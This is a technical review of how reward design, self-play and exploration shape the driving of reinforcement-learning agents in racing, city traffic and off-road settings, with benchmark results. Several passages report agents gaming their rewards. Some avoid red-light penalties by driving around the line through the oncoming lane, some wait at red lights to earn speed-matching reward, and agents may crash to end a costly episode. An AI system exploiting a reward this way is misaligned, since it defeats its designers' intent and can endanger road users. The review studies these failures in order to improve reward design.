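Designers can help without changing the reward, by putting knowledge of driving into the training data or the practice situations. Stachowicz and colleagues took half of each batch of training data from the slow introductory lap. When they left this data out on the hairpin course, the best lap took 16.0 seconds instead of 10.9, and the median of the last laps was 62.6 seconds, with 12 collisions. Their agent also relied on an image-processing network they had already trained on recordings from a different robot. For GT Sophy, a retired competitive player helped choose race situations to practise, because some chances to overtake come up only a few times in a race, if at all.

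### Smooth controls and tyre wear

The agents found smooth paths when those were fast, but there is much less evidence that they learned smooth control. GT Sophy's 2022 reward had no term for smooth steering, and in a corner at the Le Mans circuit, Fraga's steering and pedal movements were much smoother than the agent's. Part of the difference came from the equipment, since GT Sophy changed its commands ten times a second and a human player's controls can change 60 times. Smooth control does have some value in racing. When Fuchs and colleagues added more than 2% noise to their agent's observations, its controls became jittery and it lost speed.

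Most later designers included smoothness in the reward. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, trained an agent to race from a small camera image and the car's own sensors. Starting last of 20 cars on three tracks, it generally won by a larger margin than a human world champion, though on one track it spent longer touching other cars. Two of the eight terms in its reward were for smooth steering. One penalised each change of steering angle, and the other penalised turning the wheel one way and then straight back.

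| Agent | Measures that limit abrupt control or sliding |
|---|---|
| Fuchs and colleagues | Limit on changes in steering and pedals, in tests only |
| GT Sophy, 2022 | Penalty for tyre slip on two of three tracks |
| FastRLAP | Each command must be close to the previous one |
| Subosits and colleagues | Penalties for tyre slip and for very fast steering and pedal movements |
| Lee and colleagues | Two steering penalties, and at most 3 degrees of steering change per step |
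| Sivashangaran and colleagues | Penalty for switching from full lock one way to full lock the other |

It is unclear how many of these measures were necessary. Lee and colleagues tested their agent without various parts of its network and training method, but not without the steering terms. Sivashangaran and colleagues kept their steering penalty in all three versions of the reward. They report that the penalty makes no difference to lap times in simulation but stops a real car from weaving. The simulator left out the delay in a real steering motor and the way a sudden reversal unsettles the car, so the agent could not discover in simulation that smooth steering helps in real racing.

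A racing driver wants tyres to last for many laps, but Subosits and colleagues' training drives lasted only about a lap and a quarter. They therefore penalised the car when its tyres slid at more than a threshold angle, as a proxy for wear. An agent could in principle learn to spare its tyres from a full race with realistic wear. But with their discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward one lap later has only about 0.006% of its full weight, so the agent would have almost no reason to save its tyres for the next lap, however long it trained.

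Their pedal penalty also shows how much smoothness in racing differs from passenger comfort. It applied only to pedal movements faster than any in the human recordings, and it exempted releasing the throttle and pressing the brake. The researchers wanted the agent to switch from full throttle to hard braking as quickly as possible at the end of a straight, which a passenger would object to.

### Why racing suits this view

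The agents clearly learned to lose little speed, since they matched or beat very good human drivers without being given target speeds. They learned only part of what makes a speed safe, which was how fast they could take a bend without leaving the track. Time trials on an empty track do not teach a car to slow down for a possible obstacle around the corner. The agents learned smooth paths where these saved time, but they did not reliably learn smooth controls, and comfort affected the rewards only incidentally.

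Racing is a favourable test for outcome rewards. It has one main goal, which a clock can measure. The physics are either known well enough to simulate or stable enough to learn while driving, and mistakes do little harm. Sivashangaran and colleagues' agent crashed 15,747 times in training, and GT Sophy accumulated more than 45,000 hours of driving. None of these cars carried passengers, so ride comfort did not matter.

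Even in racing, outcome rewards worked less well when other people's expectations mattered. With a reward for progress alone, GT Sophy could learn to follow a fast opponent without trying to pass, so its designers added a reward for gaining ground on other cars. They also had to make it race fairly, but the rules of motorsport leave much to the judgement of officials, who decide which driver caused a collision. When the designers tried to penalise only the collisions that were GT Sophy's fault, test drivers and officials found it far too aggressive. The designers then penalised every collision, with extra penalties for the worst kinds. At Le Mans, raising the general penalty made GT Sophy too timid, so they added a penalty for unsporting collisions.

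The final choice still depended on people. A committee reviewed videos and test results, and test drivers raced against the remaining candidates and reported how they behaved. In July 2021, a team of four GT Sophy cars lost to four of the best human players by 86 points to 70. In October, after changes to the training, the network and the rewards, it won the rematch by 104 to 52.

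## Outcome rewards and self-play on ordinary roads

Time alone can't measure how well a car drives in traffic, but some designers still use a reward almost as simple as those used in racing. One example is highway-env, a set of simplified driving tasks. *Rewards*, a page of the Farama Foundation's documentation for the software, explains that the designers do not want to specify every aspect of good driving. They reward speed, penalise collisions and expect suitable behaviour to emerge from learning. For example, they expect the agent to learn to keep a safe distance from the car in front because that car could brake at any time.

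Suppose two cars travel at 25 metres per second, one behind the other, and can brake equally hard. If the rear car starts braking half a second after the front one, it needs a gap of at least 12.5 metres to avoid a collision. Until the front car brakes, a gap of 5 metres earns the same reward as a gap of 15, because the speed is the same. An agent can learn to keep the longer gap only if cars in the simulator sometimes brake suddenly. The designer therefore has to decide how the other cars behave instead of choosing a following distance.

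Even a reward with two terms needs care. The highway-env designers avoid negative rewards because an agent that expects to lose points for the rest of the drive may crash to end it early. If 40 steps remain and the reward is −0.5 per step and −1 for a crash, crashing at once returns −1 and driving on returns −20. Adding 1 to every reward changes these returns to 0 and 20.

### A reward for completing the route

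Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, tried a similarly simple reward for city traffic in the CARLA simulator. At each step, the car earns

RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completed during the step. Each p is a factor that equals 1 while the car obeys a particular rule, such as the speed limit, and drops below 1 when it doesn't. A major infraction, such as a collision, ends the drive, as in Sivashangaran and colleagues' racing reward. T is an extra 1-point penalty for collisions and red-light violations. The whole route is worth 100 points, so a car cannot keep collecting reward by circling a roundabout.

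Comfort is one of the factors. Suppose it drops to 0.5 when acceleration is too high, and the bend from the earlier examples, with a radius of 20 metres and a length of 31.4 metres, is part of a one-kilometre route. The bend is worth 3.14 of the route's 100 points, and a car that exceeds the comfort limit all the way round loses 1.57 of them, whatever its speed. This avoids one weakness of a fixed penalty per time step, which adds up to less the faster the car gets through the bend. But a car far above the limit still loses no more than one just above it.

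Jaeger and colleagues point out that designers need human data to set comfort limits because comfort is subjective. They had no such data for CARLA's vehicles, so they chose wide limits, and they warn that the resulting driving might be uncomfortable in a real car.

They compared their reward with that of Roach, an earlier CARLA agent. Roach's reward adds up several terms, including how closely the car's speed, position and heading match values from hand-written rules. This gives the agent frequent guidance, but it also rewards a car for standing at a red light, because the car then has exactly the prescribed speed. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so some agents learned to wait through the green phase for the next red light. Many later stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights.

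The researchers also varied the batch size, the number of recorded steps that the training algorithm averages over for each policy update. The table gives the average driving scores from five training runs. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

| Reward | 256 steps per batch | 1,024 steps per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum of several terms | 34 | 2 |
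| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

The more detailed guidance helped with small batches, but with larger ones Roach's agents did not drive at all on many routes, because a stationary car in its lane still earned the rewards for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that averaging over more steps removes random variation that would otherwise help an agent escape such a local optimum. The agents were just starting to accelerate when training ended, so more training might also have helped.

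Large batches matter because they let many simulators collect experience in parallel. With batches of 16,384 steps and 300 million steps of training, the route-completion agent scored 64. An agent that imitated a rule-based planner scored 62. The planner itself scored 73, but it was given details of upcoming hazards that no real car would have. The route-completion agent also drove 31% faster on average than the planner. This is good evidence that a simple outcome reward can work in traffic if the agent gets enough training, and that a detailed reward can become a handicap.

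### Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play

The other vehicles in CARLA follow fixed rules, but in self-play copies of the learning policy control them, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the agent does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained this way in a simulator called Gigaflow. In each simulated world, one network controlled up to 150 road users, from pedestrians to trucks, which had to reach random destinations on altered versions of eight maps. In under ten days on eight graphics processors, these road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. The training used no recordings of human drivers.

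To keep the copies from all driving alike, the researchers gave each one its own size, responsiveness to the controls and reward weights. Each agent could observe its own weights but not those of others, so it had to be ready for both cautious and reckless drivers. Up to 10% of the agents also braked sharply at random moments, and up to 5% occasionally failed to see other vehicles. An agent has no reason to keep its distance until it has experienced this kind of sudden braking.

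The agents learned behaviours that no reward term describes. They took turns merging, made three-point turns when the oncoming car stopped, and chose another route when an obstacle blocked the road 156 metres ahead. Some of these skills took a very long time to learn. At a bottleneck where several lanes merged into one, cars from the far lane only sometimes got through after 3 million kilometres of training, but did so reliably after 90 million.

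The finished policy beat the best earlier systems on three families of benchmarks. On three sets of CARLA routes it scored 92 to 99, compared with 83 to 92 for the strongest rival. On nuPlan, which recreates recorded traffic from four cities, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2. On Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recorded traffic, it scored 99.16, and the best earlier policy scored at most 94.3. On Waymax it covered 7% more distance than the human drivers in the recordings, so it did not avoid collisions by driving slowly. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the researchers judged five of them to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

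In a long test within Gigaflow, the cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. The researchers cite about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. The two figures are hardly comparable, because every car in the test ran the same policy, with weights that favoured safety, and the researchers had removed the random disturbances from the cars' motion.

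### Smoothness in Gigaflow's reward and controls

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward function "minimalistic". It doesn't specify a speed for bends, a following distance or who should go first at a junction. But it has many terms, and about half of them describe how the car should drive.

| What the car does | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaches a waypoint or its destination | 1 |
| Collides | −(0 to 3), and −0.1 for each m/s of speed |
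| Leaves the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Crosses a stop line at a red light | −(0 to 1) |
| Exceeds a comfort limit | −(0 to 0.1) per step for each limit |
| Deviates from the direction of its lane | Small penalty, random weight |
| Deviates from its preferred position in the lane | Small penalty, random weight |
| Moves forwards along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | Up to 0.0025 per second |
| Reverses | −(0.00025 to 0.0075) per second |
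| Takes time without standing still | −0.000025 per second |

The comfort limits are 3 m/s² for forward and sideways acceleration and 5 m/s³ for jerk. In the long test, the comfort weight was 0.05. Each training step lasts 0.3 seconds and the discount factor γ is 0.999, so arriving 50 steps later reduces the value of a one-point destination reward by about 0.05. If only the destination reward is weighed against discomfort, an agent with this weight does better by arriving 15 seconds later than by braking above the limit for a single step. This reward therefore penalizes ordinary discomfort much more than the junction reward discussed earlier, which barely penalized it.

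The researchers ran the trained policy on nuPlan scenes with 200 random sets of reward weights, which makes the effect of the comfort term visible. When the comfort weight was near zero, the cars turned more aggressively to stay in their lane and collect the centring reward. The same network, after 1.6 billion kilometres of practice, therefore drove smoothly or harshly depending on the comfort weight.

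The controls also limit how harshly the car can move. The agent chooses jerk rather than a pedal position or steering angle. Each of its 12 commands combines a forward jerk of −15, −4, 0 or 4 m/s³ with a sideways jerk of −4, 0 or 4 m/s³. The simulator multiplies these by the car's responsiveness, which is at most 1.25, so a jerk of 4 m/s³ becomes at most 5 m/s³, the comfort limit. Nine of the commands always stay within that limit, and the other three are for hard braking. Even an agent that picked commands at random would change its acceleration fairly gently much of the time.

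Another rule sets acceleration to zero whenever it would change sign. Suppose a car is slowing at 1 m/s² and the agent chooses a jerk of 4 m/s³ for one step. Without the rule, acceleration would rise by 1.2 to +0.2 m/s². Choosing −4 m/s³ in the next step would bring it back to −1 m/s², so the car could never hold a steady speed. With the rule, acceleration stops at zero and can stay there. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they added the rule to make waiting and steady driving easier and to produce smoother paths.

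The simulator also limits acceleration to 5 m/s² for braking and 4 m/s² sideways. The sideways limit affects speed as well as comfort, because it means a car can follow the 20-metre bend at no more than 8.9 metres per second, or 32 km/h. If it goes faster, it cannot turn tightly enough and may leave the road. The agents learned to take this into account, and their value estimates were lower for a sharp corner at 72 km/h than at 36 km/h. But the simulator's limit set the cornering speed they had to learn, as if the coefficient of friction μ were about 0.4 on every road. That is lower than on a wet road and higher than on snow.

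The paper's title therefore fits some objectives better than others. Merging, giving way and planning around obstacles emerged from practice with other cars. Slowing for bends also emerged, but from a cornering limit the designers had chosen. Smoothness came largely from the comfort penalty, the jerk-based controls and the rule for zero acceleration.

### Learning the simulator's physics

At the University of Tartu in Estonia, Sisask et al. tried to build a similar system that could eventually drive a real car in their city. They used a map with 436 kilometres of lanes and a fast open simulator called PufferDrive. In early experiments, the agents took sharp bends at speeds that no real car could manage. The simulator didn't limit friction, so a car could follow any curve its steering allowed at any speed. The agents had explored thoroughly, and the speeds they found were good ones for a simulator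 in which cars couldn't skid.

The researchers then gave each car a random coefficient of friction between 0.7 and 1.3, so the grip limit in the 20-metre bend ranges from 42 to 57 km/h, depending on the car. The agent cannot observe its coefficient, so it has to choose a speed without knowing its limit. At 48 km/h, about a third of the cars would slide.

One of the researchers' two networks has a memory and could in principle infer the grip from how the car has responded so far. The other receives only information about the current moment, so it must use the same speed for all levels of grip. Neither was trained with grip below μ = 0.7, although Tartu has wet roads and icy winters. On a wet road with μ = 0.5, the limit in the example bend is 36 km/h, and training gave even the most cautious agent no reason to learn to drive that slowly there.

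Steering caused a similar problem. PufferDrive carried out every command exactly, but in CARLA the commands act on the car less directly. The agents made no meaningful progress there because they steered too much or too little. Even a small steering error can take a car off its path. For a car with axles 2.7 metres apart, a steering angle of 10 degrees gives a turning radius of 15.3 metres. If the wheels turn only 9 degrees, the radius is 17 metres, and after a quarter turn the car is 1.7 metres off its path unless it corrects itself. An agent that has never seen such an error has had no reason to learn to correct it.

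The researchers solved this by multiplying each car's steering and acceleration by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. They describe this variation as crucial for driving in CARLA. Unlike agents in Gigaflow, these agents could not observe how responsive their own car was.

An agent that explores in a simulator therefore learns the simulator's physics, whether or not they match the road. Stachowicz and colleagues trained their small car on real slippery tiles, so the friction was automatically right, but in a simulator someone has to set it. A designer who rewards only outcomes no longer has to specify a speed for each bend, but has to choose the range of friction from which the agent will work out that speed. This is usually the better task, because engineers can measure friction and one range serves every bend. But a mistake is harder to notice, because an agent that takes bends too fast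 for the real road will still score well in the simulator where it trained.

The Tartu setup also did less than Gigaflow's to make driving smooth. The Tartu agents choose acceleration directly and can switch from 4 m/s² of acceleration to 4 m/s² of braking within a tenth of a second, a jerk of 80 m/s³. Their reward penalises acceleration above 3 m/s² but not jerk. Sisask et al. report no comfort score for CARLA or Waymax, so it is unclear how unpleasant the ride would be.

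### Traffic rules among copies of one driver

On CARLA's routes, the Tartu agents scored 17 to 30, compared with Gigaflow's 92 to 99. Their networks were about a tenth of the size, and they trained on 57 and 630 years of simulated driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. The researchers examined the failures closely, so their study is a useful test of what agents learn from self-play.

The agents received no reward for stopping at stop signs. The map of Tartu does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so the researchers treated them all as yield signs. In CARLA, where cars must stop at stop signs, they watched 117 violations. In 62% of them, no other vehicle was at the junction or the agent did not need to interact with one. In 24%, the agent did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous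 situation. The agents had mostly learned to stop when stopping prevents a collision, but they had no incentive to stop on an empty road just because the law requires it.

The agents also had their own way of deciding who goes first. Sisask et al. set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both kept their speed. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, even though the other car had the stop line. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the agents, the outcome changed in only one scene. The agents apparently relied on the cars' positions and speeds instead, which works as long as the other driver is a copy of the same agent.

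At pedestrian crossings, the agents stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, they stopped in 14% of cases, drove past behind her in 71% and cut in front of her in 15%. Passing behind someone avoids a collision and saves time, so it earns more reward than stopping. It may well frighten the pedestrian, but the reward does not account for that.

Red lights did have their own penalty. The simulator represents a light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and the agent loses points for crossing the line while it is red. Some agents avoided the penalty by driving around the end of the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction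 when the light turns red.

This loophole came from a written rule, not from an outcome, as a supporter of outcome rewards could point out. But without the rule, the agents would probably have ignored red lights whenever the junction was clear. The researchers suggest an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red. They have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded correctly, so for yielding they consider learning from human data instead.

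Training an agent among copies of itself can also hide weaknesses in avoiding collisions. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* introduces a benchmark that tests the same policy in different kinds of traffic. One of its agents trained by self-play with a simple reward for reaching its goal, staying on the road and not colliding. On 1,000 highly interactive scenes, it scored 59 out of 100 among copies of itself, 47 among cars that imitated human traffic, 45 among cars that followed simple rules, and 37 among recorded human drivers, who could not react to it.

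Some of these differences may reflect how difficult each kind of traffic is. But a planner that used hand-written rules, and turned to the self-play agent only when every rule-based option failed, scored 57 among the rule-following cars and 63 among the imitators, so higher scores than the self-play agent's were possible in the same traffic. The self-play agent had learned what distance and speed are safe when every other car drives as it does.

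The benchmark gives comfort little weight. A drive that ends in a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal scores zero. A successful drive earns up to 50% for staying aligned with the lane, 30% for staying near its centre and 20% for comfort, so a policy could score 80% with a very uncomfortable ride.

### Comfort and realism in newer systems

Later self-play systems have kept most of Gigaflow's reward but changed the simulated world. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) fills street maps from real cities with parked cars, roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. Its agents also learned without human demonstrations. The reward can vary in 23 parameters across vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. For cars, the comfort term counts how many of four limits the agent exceeds at each step, two for acceleration and two for jerk, regardless of how far it exceeds them.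 The action for cars is again jerk.

Wu and colleagues compared their agent with others on nuPlan. The table gives the overall scores and two component scores, all out of 100.

| Driver | Overall | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded human drive | 82.1 | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Urban Driver, trained on human driving | 53.1 | 87.2 | 99.3 |
| PDM-Closed, hand-written rules | 92.1 | 90.3 | 94.7 |
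| CaRL | 90.6 | 91.3 | 88.6 |
| Gigaflow | 93.8 | 93.6 | 96.4 |
| TerraZero | 94.2 | 92.9 | 97.9 |

The replay scores badly overall because it cannot react when the simulated traffic departs from the recording. Urban Driver has the best comfort score but the worst overall score because it often collides. CaRL has the lowest comfort score in the table, while the two systems with jerk-based controls and a penalty for each violation come close to the human recording in comfort. Those design choices may explain their smoothness, but the systems differ in too many other ways to prove it. Wu and colleagues also adjusted their agent's reward weights for each benchmark, without retraining it, so its comfort score partly reflects their choice of weights.

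nuPlan is an easy test in some respects. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* shows that a planner can do well on it by following the lane and checking for collisions. On InterPlan, a set of harder scenes with roadworks, accidents and jaywalkers, TerraZero's agent scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier planner. In a larger version of that test, its scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road were above 95, but its progress score was only 67. The agent had learned to be safe in unusual situations at a considerable loss of speed, although its reward pays it to reach its goal and to keep moving.

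Smooth driving is not necessarily humanlike. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures realism by how likely the recorded human movements would be under the simulated driving. On its 2023 scale, recorded human driving scores 0.72 and a policy under which nobody moves scores 0.50. Gigaflow scored 0.62 and TerraZero 0.63, so each closed roughly half of that gap. Gigaflow's cars learned through self-play to avoid each other, but they fell furthest short of human driving in forward speed, where they scored 0.26 and the human recordings 0.56.

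Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a related system, *SHRED*, in TerraZero's simulator. It raised the speed component to 0.35 and scored 0.63 overall. SHRED uses Gigaflow's reward for cars but gives pedestrians and cyclists their own rewards and physics. For example, cyclists earn more for riding near the edge of the lane, and a car's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian. When the researchers gave all road users the same rewards, physics and network components, the overall score fell to 0.60, below Gigaflow's. Much of the added realism therefore came from what the designers had specified about each kind of road user.

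Some driving behaviour did transfer without anyone specifying it for the new setting. Wu and colleagues trained one policy only on maps of American cities and tested it in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left instead of the right. Its realism score was 0.747, compared with 0.748 for a policy that had also trained on Singapore's streets. The agents had learned to follow the direction of the lanes on the map, which their reward also encouraged, rather than to favour one side of the road.

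Tyre grip is harder to account for, because maps don't show it. TerraZero varies each car's acceleration, steering response and top speed, and gives the agent these values, but it models sideways tyre forces only for trucks. Wu and colleagues list tyre friction, suspension and aerodynamics among the differences from real vehicles that random variation alone does not fully resolve. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) transfers a policy from this simulator to one that drives from camera images, again without expert demonstrations. The agent can then see the road, but the speeds it learned in self-play still depend on the simulated grip.

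## Exploration without a task reward, and costs measured by the vehicle itself

Every agent described so far earned reward for something its designers wanted, even if that was only progress. In the most literal form of learning from exploration, an agent first gathers experience without a driving goal, and its designers add one later. They hope that by then the agent will have learned enough about driving to need little further guidance.

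Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *InDRiVE*, tried exploration without a task reward in the CARLA simulator. Their agent earns reward for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. They published a first version in March 2025 and a more thorough one in December.

### Turning disagreement into a reward

The agent builds a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next from the current situation and the chosen action. InDRiVE uses an existing design, DreamerV3, which compresses each camera image into a short code and predicts the next code. Training repeats four steps.

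1. The agent drives and stores what it observed and did.
2. The world model trains on these recordings.
3. Eight small extra networks train on the same recordings, and each makes its own prediction of the next code. The reward for an action is the variance of their predictions, averaged over the 1,024 numbers in the code.
4. The policy practises inside the world model, on imagined drives of 15 steps, and learns to choose actions that lead to high variance. Then it drives in the simulator again.

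The eight networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. Suppose, for simplicity, that one of the numbers they predict is the probability that the car will slide. For a bend the agent has never taken fast, four networks predict 0.1 and the other four predict 0.9, so the variance is 0.16. After enough attempts, all eight predict about 0.9, so the variance is close to zero and the agent gains almost nothing by repeating the manoeuvre.

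A simpler curiosity reward is based on the agent's prediction errors. This fails when an outcome is random, because the errors never go away. *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2022) discusses this as the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent keeps watching a screen full of random noise. Rewarding disagreement between networks largely avoids the problem. If an event is as unpredictable as a coin toss, all eight networks eventually predict 0.5, and the variance between their predictions is zero.

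### How well the curious agent drove

In the December version of *InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), the agent explored a small simulated town for 500,000 steps, or about 14 hours of driving. The researchers then froze the policy and tested it on four routes in that town and four in a town it had never seen. The agent received no directions, so the tests measured basic car control, not navigation. A drive succeeded if the car reached the end without colliding, crossing a lane marking, leaving the road or driving the wrong way.

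The agent succeeded in 75.7% of drives in the familiar town and 73.2% in the new one. Agents trained with two rewards based on prediction errors succeeded less often, with rates of 62.6% and 48.6% for ICM and 68.6% and 55.8% for RND.

The rules for ending a drive probably explain much of why an agent with no driving goal stays in its lane. In training, a drive ended as soon as the car did anything that counted as a failure in the tests, or if it stood almost still for a minute. The agent's reward was a variance, which is never negative, so an agent whose drive ended lost all the reward it could still have collected, like Sivashangaran and colleagues' racing agent after a crash. The rules therefore penalised bad driving even though the designers had left out a task reward.

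These rules may also explain part of InDRiVE's lead. The paper's formulas for ICM and RND subtract a running average from the reward, so the reward is often negative. An agent trained that way would lose little, on average, by ending a drive early.

Khanzada and Kwon then trained each agent for another 10,000 steps, about 17 minutes of driving, with a task reward. The car gains points for passing waypoints and reaching its destination, and loses points for collisions, straying from the lane centre, taking time and departing from a target speed. The designers set this target at 5 metres per second for lane following and 3 for collision avoidance, so the agent did not have to work out a suitable speed from experience.

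The table gives the success rates after this training. The last agent used the same world-model design but trained on the task reward from the start.

| Agent | Steps with task reward | Lane following, familiar / new town | Collision avoidance, familiar / new town |
|---|---|---|---|
| InDRiVE | 10,000 | 97.6% / 93.7% | 96.4% / 94.8% |
| RND | 10,000 | 95.7% / 95.0% | 93.6% / 88.8% |
| ICM | 10,000 | 81.7% / 79.6% | 93.0% / 85.0% |
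| DreamerV3, task reward only | 510,000 | 100% / 89.0% | 92.1% / 88.4% |

InDRiVE outperformed the task-trained agent in the new town, using about 2% as many rewarded steps. This is good evidence that first exploring without a task reward helps an agent learn a task more quickly, at least in small simulated towns.

The March results were less consistent. After fine-tuning, the InDRiVE agent committed infractions in 3.9% of lane-following drives in the familiar town and in none in the new one, compared with about 36% in both towns for DreamerV3. But it did worse than DreamerV3 in collision avoidance, with infraction rates of 33.9% in the familiar town and 17.0% in the new one, compared with 24.6% and 2.0%. The March paper also gives the same two success rates, 64.52% and 64.06%, for InDRiVE before fine-tuning and for DreamerV3 in lane following, so one of the pairs may be a mistake.

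### Knowing how the car responds

The world model contains knowledge that almost any driving objective could use, such as how far the car turns for a given steering command, but no preference for one result over another. An agent that has often slid off a bend can predict the slide accurately and so no longer finds it interesting, but it has not learned that sliding is bad.

Seeking surprise gives the agent no reason to drive smoothly either. While the eight networks still predict different effects from pumping the throttle, pumping it earns more reward than holding it steady. Once their predictions agree, both actions earn almost no reward.

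In the March version, Khanzada and Kwon added a hand-written penalty to the exploration phase to make the driving smoother, although they describe the training as purely intrinsic. The agent lost 0.5 points whenever its steering command exceeded a threshold. This discourages large steering angles but not sudden changes between small ones.

The December version does not list this penalty, but it restricts the agent to three steering positions (30% left, straight ahead and 30% right) and three throttle settings, with no brake. The agent therefore cannot learn when to brake for a bend, and it can hardly follow a smooth path with so few steering positions. Neither paper reports jerk or travel time, so the experiments leave open whether a curious agent with ordinary controls would learn a suitable cornering speed more quickly once it was rewarded for doing so.

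### Learning the intermediate rewards

Devidze and colleagues' method, EXPLORS, keeps a given goal from the start but lets the agent work out the intermediate rewards. At each step, the agent receives the sum of three parts: the given reward, a learned reward, and a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The bonus is

B = λ/√N

where λ sets its size and N is the number of earlier visits plus a constant. If λ and the constant are both 1, the bonus is 1 point on the first visit, 0.5 after three visits and 0.1 after 99.

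The learned reward increases for actions that lead to a higher return, under the given reward, than the policy usually achieves from the same state. Suppose that braking before a bend makes the car more likely to finish its drive. The learned reward for braking then rises, so the agent gets feedback immediately instead of many steps later. This serves the same purpose as reward shaping, but the designer doesn't have to know in advance that braking helps.

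EXPLORS still needs the given reward to cover everything that matters. If that reward ignores comfort, and harsh and gentle braking lead to the same return, the learned reward has no basis for favouring gentle braking. Devidze and colleagues tested the method on small artificial tasks, such as navigating rooms, not on driving.

### Roughness as a cost

A vehicle can also measure some effects of its driving directly. In *How Does It Feel?*, Guaman Castro, Triest and colleagues (2022) used such measurements to help an off-road vehicle choose smoother ground. Their system learns to predict a cost, and a conventional planner looks for a path with a low total cost. It does not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

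1. An accelerometer records vertical acceleration for one second. The system adds up the power of all vibrations between 1 and 30 cycles per second and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.
2. The system stores this cost with the vehicle's speed and a picture of the ground it has just crossed, a patch 2 metres square from an overhead map of colour and height.
3. A neural network learns to predict the cost from the patch and the speed. The training data came from about five hours of driving.
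4. On a new drive, the network predicts the cost of patches all over a map 12 metres square, seven or eight times a second. The planner adds up the costs along each possible path, plus a weight times the distance still left to the goal.

The power of a regular vibration is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so doubling the amplitude quadruples the measured cost. Nobody has to label pictures of gravel or grass, and the network can distinguish tall grass on smooth soil from tall grass on rocks if the two look different from above.

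The researchers compared this system with one that avoided only obstacles above a certain height. Both aimed for 3.5 metres per second, and a safety driver intervened if the vehicle was about to hit something or missed a waypoint by more than 4 metres. With this system, the number of interventions fell from 7 to 3 on a 400-metre course, from 9 to 6 on a 3,150-metre course, and from 11 to 7 on a 950-metre course. These numbers are small, and the largest reduction, 57%, is a difference of four interventions.

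Because the target speed was fixed, the costs changed where the vehicle drove but not how fast. *SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2024) made speed part of the decision. Its system stores the speed, the measured roughness and the appearance of the ground under the tyres, and updates its predictions during the drive. After a few seconds on grass, it could distinguish smooth grass from rougher vegetation. The user sets a maximum roughness, and the system estimates the highest speed that stays within it on each patch of ground. The system gradually raises its speed limit if the ride at that speed is smoother than expected, and lowers it if the ride is too rough.

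This method explores on a real vehicle and finds speeds that nobody specified. The table shows how the roughness limit affected five laps of an off-road course. Velociraptor is an earlier system that learned its costs from human driving.

| System | Interventions | Average speed | Average roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaman Castro and colleagues | 19 | 4.0 m/s | 0.23 |
| Velociraptor | 4 | 4.8 m/s | 0.27 |
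| SALON, roughness limit 0.2 | 3 | 3.6 m/s | 0.17 |
| SALON, roughness limit 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 m/s | 0.23 |

At these speeds, the stricter limit adds about 50 seconds to each kilometre. SALON can find the fastest speed for either limit, but the user has to decide whether the smoother ride is worth the extra time.

Sivaprakasam and colleagues assume that a faster ride is usually a rougher one. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation*, point out that this is not always true, since a vehicle may get stuck in a ditch at moderate speed but clear it at high speed. They describe the cost of each piece of ground at speed v by a bell-shaped curve:

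cost = A × exp(−(v − μ)²/(2σ²))

Here μ is the worst speed (not the friction coefficient), A is the cost at that speed and σ is the width of the curve. For a hypothetical ditch with A = 0.8, μ = 3 m/s and σ = 1.5 m/s, the cost is 0.33 at 1 m/s, 0.80 at 3 m/s and 0.02 at 7 m/s. To fit such curves, the researchers drove over the same ground several times at different speeds. Their planner could then choose to jump a ditch, and reduced detours by 75%.

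The cost of driving over a piece of ground can also depend on the vehicle and the direction of travel. *DGT-Map* (2026) learns a separate cost for each combination of place, heading and vehicle, again from the vehicles' own sensors.

### Ground and speeds the vehicle has never tried

A vehicle that learns only from its own sensors has no measurements of ground it has never crossed, and it could measure the roughness of an obstacle such as a tree trunk only by hitting it. Seo, Sim and Shim (2023), in *Learning Off-Road Terrain Traversability with Self-Supervisions Only*, explain that such data contain examples of passable ground but none of impassable ground. A network trained only on passable ground can easily be overconfident and classify a ditch or a fallen tree as passable.

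Designers therefore have to add the missing information about what to avoid. Guaman Castro and colleagues added a separate map that blocks anything above a chosen height. In SALON, a person marks one example of a tree, and the system also avoids anything that doesn't look like a known ground type.

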